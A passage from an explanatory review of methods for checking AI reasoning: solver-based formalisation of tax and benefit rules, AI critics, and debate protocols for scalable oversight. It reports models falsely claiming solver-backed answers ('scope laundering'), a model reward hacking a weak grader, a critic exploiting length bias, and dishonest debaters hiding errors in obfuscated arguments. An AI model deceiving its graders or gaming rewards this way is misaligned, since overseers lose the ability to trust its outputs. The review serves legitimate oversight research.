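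Some translations added premises that the contract did not contain. When translating a clause about returning materials, a model invented rules about permissions and about which obligations outlast the agreement. The models had instructions to write out the assumptions behind a contract, which may have encouraged these additions.

When the models reasoned about the formulas themselves, they were supposed to base their answers on the solver. Instead, they often reported a definite answer as if the solver had produced it, even though running the solver left the question open. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, though Qwen's rate was 28.6% when unusable programs were excluded. Developers can avoid the problem by running the solver separately and using its output. More rarely, in 0.7% to 4.4% of cases, the models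 overlooked a constraint in the formulas that gave the solver a definite answer.

### Tax rules and "reasonable" income

Tax law suits the method better because many of its rules are calculations with explicit conditions. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) used the same tax dataset as Feng and colleagues. Experts had already written the tax rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic, so the models only had to translate the facts of each case, and Prolog then computed the answer.

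Using Prolog helped most with calculating the tax owed. GPT-4o got 10% of the amounts exactly right by itself and 82% with Prolog. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro improved from 81% to 88%. On yes-or-no questions, however, all the models did better without Prolog.

The models may have seen some of these questions during training, so the researchers changed the numbers in the rules and cases. On yes-or-no questions that required a calculation, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 73% when it answered directly, but stayed at 95% with Prolog. GPT-4o's accuracy with Prolog fell from 92% to 80%. The false tax amounts in the new questions were only 1–5% away from the correct ones, which may also have made direct answers harder.

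The study computed the new answers with the same handwritten rules that the models used. If the experts had misread the statute, an answer based on their mistake would have counted as correct. The results therefore support using models to translate the facts of a case, but provide little evidence about whether models can translate the law.

Government benefits have similar rules. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) had a model translate into logic the rules of CalFresh, California's food benefit, and the reasons officials gave for 50 decisions. They also reversed each decision without changing the reason, which produced errors such as a letter telling someone that they qualify because their income is too high. The solver's verdicts were 97.7% accurate overall, but these errors are much cruder than most real ones.

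This solver tested only whether the reason and the decision were consistent with the rules. VeriCoT's test of whether a conclusion follows is stricter, because an irrelevant reason can be consistent with a decision without supporting it. Failing the solver's test doesn't show that the decision was wrong, because officials may have had a better reason than the one they gave.

One of the cases shows what a solver can and can't check. A man in San Diego County lost his benefits because his monthly income was too high. He received $728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41, while the limit used in the check was $2,082. A solver can easily compare these numbers.

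But the rules count only income that the recipient "reasonably anticipates" receiving. At his hearing, the man testified that his unemployment benefits might end that month. Without those benefits, his income was $728.11, well below the limit. A formula can include a yes-or-no entry for whether someone could reasonably anticipate the income, but a person still has to fill it in.

Words can also have a different meaning in law than in everyday use. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman from Montana who moves to Denver for a two-year programme, with no clear plans for afterwards. Many models concluded that she was still legally domiciled in Montana, since two years is not indefinite. But in law, her open plans meant that she intended to stay in Denver indefinitely. If a model translated "two years"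 as "not indefinitely", a solver could derive the wrong answer without a logical error.

### Checking the translation

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, check a formula by having a model translate it back into English and then into a second formula, which a solver compares with the first. They tested this on 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules. When the formulas still differed after attempts at repair, a separate language model was 1.4 to 2.5 times as likely to classify the English version as having drifted from the original rule.

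When a formula is translated back into English and then into logic again, the two formulas can match even if the original translation is wrong, because both can contain the same mistake. If the first formula defines prevented assaults as the number before minus the number after, the English version will probably repeat that definition, and so will the second formula. If the formulas differ, the first may still be right, since the error may have arisen in a later step.

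*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a handwritten grammar of English and a solver, rather than a language model, for the final check. The grammar generates the possible readings of a sentence, and the solver checks whether the language model's formula matches one of them. "Every student read a book," for example, can mean that they all read the same book or that each read a different one, and the system accepts a formula for either reading.

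In a test with 1,000 correct translations and 1,000 incorrect ones, FOL-Proof classified all of them correctly, while the best of three small AI graders accepted half of the incorrect ones. But the sentences were artificial, and the system gives no verdict when it can't analyse a sentence fully. On a larger set of ProofWriter puzzles, it approved every necessary translation for only 25.5% of the questions, though all of the resulting answers were correct. It would probably fail to give a verdict more often on contracts, because their sentences are much more complicated.

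*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to determine whether a failed check is due to the argument or the translation. It translates each step twice, once literally and once after restating it to make hidden assumptions explicit. If the two versions conflict, or if a harmless rewording makes the failure disappear, it attributes the failure to the translation. Otherwise it attributes the failure to the reasoning and reports a missing premise or a counterexample. For the night-bus memo, the counterexample could be a city where assaults would have fallen to 166 without the added buses, which an official could understand without reading any formulas.

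Cui and colleagues tested SymDiag on 240 pieces of reasoning that people had checked. It scored an F1 of 70.7 out of 100, the highest of the methods they compared. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the flawed reasoning and raises few false alarms. Before corrections, 46.6% of SymDiag's runs failed, including 20.1% with translation errors. Three rounds of correction eliminated almost all the translation errors, but the researchers counted only faulty syntax as a translation error. A program can run without errors and still misrepresent the argument. The same model writes both translations, so it may misread the step in the same way twice.

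### Does it help that people can inspect the formulas?

Wang and colleagues warn that people may trust a result too much because it looks formal. An official who would doubt the night-bus memo after reading it might accept it if a solver had "verified" a faulty translation of it.

But an explicit formula gives readers something specific to check. Wang and colleagues suggest using a solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle a question, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. For the confidentiality clause, the lawyer might only have to check whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which is much quicker than reviewing the whole argument.

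This works well for premises that the system lists in plain English. It is less helpful when the mistake is inside a formula, such as a bad definition of "prevented", because few lawyers or officials can read the notation. Even experts can misread it. Feng and colleagues write that a step claiming Charlie was at most 15 would have contradicted the premise about his age. But that premise only sets an upper limit of 18, which a 15-year-old meets, so the solver would find no contradiction. VeriCoT would need another premise to refute the claim.

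Checking a translation also takes time. Once experts have checked the translation of a tax or benefit rule, it can be used for thousands of cases. The argument in a policy memo is rarely reused, so it may be quicker for the official to ask the analyst what would have to be true for the buses to have prevented all 36 assaults.

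## Do critics and debates help graders find errors?

An official who can't check a whole memo could ask an AI critic to list its likely faults, or have two AI systems argue for and against it. A critic helps only if it finds real faults and the official can tell them from invented ones. For a debate to help, true objections must also be easier to defend than false ones. AI critics find many errors, but they raise false objections too. Debates have made human graders more accurate in some experiments and made no difference in others.

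### Written criticism

Saunders and colleagues (2022) had language models write critiques of summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) did the same for AI-written code. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the critiques helped people find flaws, but the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. In the code study, the critic did better than individual people, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

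More recent tests used scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to leading AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The missing comparison in the night-bus memo is also an omission. Litvak did not count false alarms, so we don't know how many objections an editor would have to read to find the 71 errors.

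*SPOT*, a 2025 test, contains 91 errors in published papers that the papers' authors had confirmed. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that no model found more than 21.1% of them, and that at most 6.1% of a model's objections matched a confirmed error. Even at 6.1%, an editor would read about 16 objections for each confirmed error. Some of the other objections may have identified real errors that nobody had confirmed, and newer models would probably do better.

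Experts were more impressed by AI reviews in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review. One scientist said a GPT-5.2 criticism was among the most damaging in any of the reviews because it challenged the paper's internal consistency. But GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were correct less often than the human reviewer's, and AI reviews overlapped much more than human reviews did.

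Another program could try to remove the invented faults. *HalluPeer* (2026) tests this using reviews with planted claims that the reviewed paper contradicts or doesn't support. General-purpose checkers often confused these claims with legitimate criticism, though training them on scientific reviews helped considerably. In *DIAGPaper* (2026), an AI agent plays the paper's author and contests each criticism, and only those backed by specific evidence in the paper remain. This could remove many false alarms, but also might remove a correct complaint about an omission, since the critic can't quote a comparison that the author left out.

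Graders' accuracy also depends on which parts of an AI's work they see. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked 280 AI-written sentences for which an AI fact-checker had low confidence in its verdict. The fact-checker judged 60.5% of them correctly, and people without help judged 69.3% correctly. When people saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found, their accuracy rose to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict removed the benefit, because people then followed the AI when it was wrong. Once participants had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate.

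### The first debate experiments

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through a game in which two of them take turns making short statements and a person decides which one gave the most information that was true and useful. If one debater makes a false claim, the other can point to the weakest part of the claim, and the person has to judge only that part.

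Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the grader can often ask it questions. In many experiments, they make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues point out that this can make consultancy an unfairly weak comparison, because an AI system that chose its own answer would often be right more than half the time.

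Khan and colleagues (2024) used the QuALITY reading task, hiding the passage from graders but letting debaters quote from it. Graders were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, and making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. Making consultants more persuasive reduced accuracy, because graders agreed with them more often whether they were right or wrong.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as graders and tested them on mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images, as well as reading. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on tasks where no text was hidden from the grader, and on those tasks debate did not consistently beat the grader answering alone.

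### Debates with human graders

Two later experiments measured people's accuracy before and after they read the arguments:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Claims about COVID-19, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known technologies, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known technologies, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The COVID-19 results come from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), in which 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones, judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The AI systems had scientific sources to cite. The main danger of consultancy was that it talked people out of correct answers. People kept a correct answer only 49.3% of the time when the consultant argued against it.

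Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Accuracy rose by 16 points to 57.6% after a debate, but it had started almost 9 points below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only confused people into guessing would have produced over half of that rise. The percentages imply 92 answers, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, so the final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing. There is better evidence that the debates helped in a larger sample, which included people who later discussed the debates in groups and was right 61.3% of the time. The group discussions then left accuracy almost unchanged, much as discussion failed to raise experts' overall agreement in the TASTE study.

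A test that included legal questions found no overall benefit from showing people arguments for both sides. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions with two possible answers each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. All participants could question an AI model that they knew was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This half answered correctly 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone was correct 75% of the time.

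Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. People who read both were also less influenced by the model in general, which helps when it is wrong but can hurt when it is right.

Jain and colleagues also tried a short debate by showing people two AI fact-checks with opposite verdicts. The debate neither helped nor hurt, but people did significantly better when they saw only the search results and quotations.

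### Is the truth easier to defend?

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether persuasive tricks can outweigh the advantage of being right. Two AI debaters used the same facts to accuse different suspects in a detective story. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to add logical fallacies, jargon or length, or to make an early point dominate the argument. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

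On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might cancel out, but the experiment didn't test this. The effect could also be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only the rewritten debates that changed at least one AI grader's verdict.

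Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when that side spoke second. This difference may come from the stories rather than the speaking order. The researchers used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each, so the two in which that side spoke second may have been harder.

Carro and colleagues found some indirect evidence against the idea that the truth has an advantage. They had three copies of the same AI model read a debate and then discuss it. A copy that alone held the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed when the group contained different models. These were discussions among graders, though, and debaters who have to defend a fixed position may behave differently.

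In law, the choice of grader may also matter. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, two law graduates read pairs of arguments for the same side of a case and predicted which would be more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs (56%). AI graders consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked them last.

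### Debates with AI graders

Elasky and colleagues paired stronger models with weaker AI graders on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The grader could see the problem and the proposed answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with the answer. In three of five pairings, adding the critic improved the grader's verdicts and reduced false approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the grader at recognising wrong answers, and the grader checked answers much less often after reading the critic's opinion.

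A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further exchanges made no measurable difference. If this holds for memos, a council could get most of the benefit of a debate from one good critic, as long as the grader checks the criticism.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI grader to supply the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the grader accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the model also learned to criticise solutions, the grader remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key.

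This worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the grader was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues could measure such problems only because they had an answer key.

Debate may also be a poor format for weak graders. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two AI systems work together to resolve their disagreement. The weakest grader was 6.3 percentage points more accurate with this method than with debate, but two stronger graders were about 3 or 4 points less accurate.

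### Disputes without a hidden text

In the reading experiments, a debater can often win by quoting a sentence that the grader hasn't seen. The advantage of debate shrinks when graders can read the passage themselves, which suggests that it comes more from finding evidence than from exposing bad reasoning.

Finding evidence is still useful. A critic of the night-bus memo could quote a sentence showing that the cited study is about something else, or look up how much assaults fell in comparable cities. But the analyst might reply that those cities are too different for a fair comparison, and a quotation couldn't settle that disagreement.

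The evidence that debate helps when both sides rely on the same facts but differ over what they show is weak. The detective stories involved this kind of dispute, and the verdicts depended partly on rhetoric. Rahman and colleagues' debaters could cite scientific papers, so their results are closer to the reading task. Recchia and colleagues' questions on law and medicine are probably the closest to professional disputes, and arguments for both answers brought no clear overall improvement. However, the participants were not experts, and the study used an AI model from 2023.

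### One false step in a long argument

Even a skilled and honest critic may be unable to find the error in a long argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-argument problem. They ran debates between people about physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

Suppose an analyst defends a forecast with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow. One step is false, but neither the analyst nor the critic knows which. The critic has enough experience with such forecasts to know that the conclusion is wrong, but can't explain this to the official. The official has time to check ten steps.

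If the official picks the steps at random, there is a 99% chance that all ten will be true, whereas in a sound argument this would be a certainty. An official who initially gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound should therefore, after finding all ten true, raise this only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99), or about 50.3%. The critic can't help by choosing the steps, because the critic doesn't know where the error is either.

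Prime numbers provide an example. A computer test can quickly show that a very large number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, which can be practically impossible. Instead, the honest debater could probably explain to the grader why the test is trustworthy. Barnes and Christiano thought that for some of their physics arguments, the honest debater had no similar way to convince the grader.

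Writing out every step for the grader may not be possible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for an AI system can become far too long when written in a form people can judge.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the critic doesn't have to find the false step. One AI system, the prover, defends a claim, and the other, the estimator, assigns probabilities:

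1. The prover divides the claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each one is to be true, and how these probabilities depend on each other.
3. The prover picks one of the smaller claims to pursue and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns more if the estimator's probabilities are further off and the prover has correctly said in which direction.

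The prover might first divide the 1,000-step argument into ten parts of 100 steps. The estimator can't identify which part contains the error, so it gives each part a 90% chance of being right and adds that exactly one is wrong. This rejects the conclusion without locating the error. The prover can't locate the error either, and will probably pick a part that is entirely true. The estimate for that part is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover keeps dividing by ten, the next estimate can be off by 1 point, and the one after that by 0.1. The prover therefore receives very little reward for its false argument.

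A correct argument of the same kind can fail too. If all 1,000 steps are true, the estimator can still claim that one is false and give each a 99.9% chance of being true. Each estimate is again only 0.1 percentage points off, so an honest prover earns little by pointing out the error. The rules reject both arguments because they provide no way to distinguish the correct one from the flawed one.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small. For the 1,000-step argument, ρ is 1,000, because a 0.1% doubt about each step could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.

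Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give an example from social science in which a claim is true if most of 99 papers are correct and support it. If a debater says 66 do but the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be bad. Someone who checks ten of them at random has about a 96% chance of finding a bad one. If the debater says only 50 do, a single bad paper could overturn the claim, and someone who checks ten has only a 20% chance of finding it. Only the argument from 66 papers is stable, with a ρ of about 4.

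Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the prover knows whether each smaller claim is true and that the person's final judgment is correct. The estimator may need more computing power than the prover, and the upper bound on the extra power rises steeply with the number of parts in each round. The guarantee against false arguments holds only on average over many questions. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors found and corrected the error.

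Li and colleagues propose simpler rules, under which the critic either shows that an argument is too fragile or picks one part to dispute. Their guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. They also prove that no other rules can do substantially better without further assumptions about how people judge claims, so arguments that a single error could overturn will still take a lot of work to check. All these results are mathematical, and the experiments with people and AI graders used simpler kinds of debate.

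The proofs also assume that people can easily tell whether the parts, if all true, would establish the conclusion. An official who didn't notice the night-bus memo's missing comparison would get this wrong, and the debate would then check only claims that are true.
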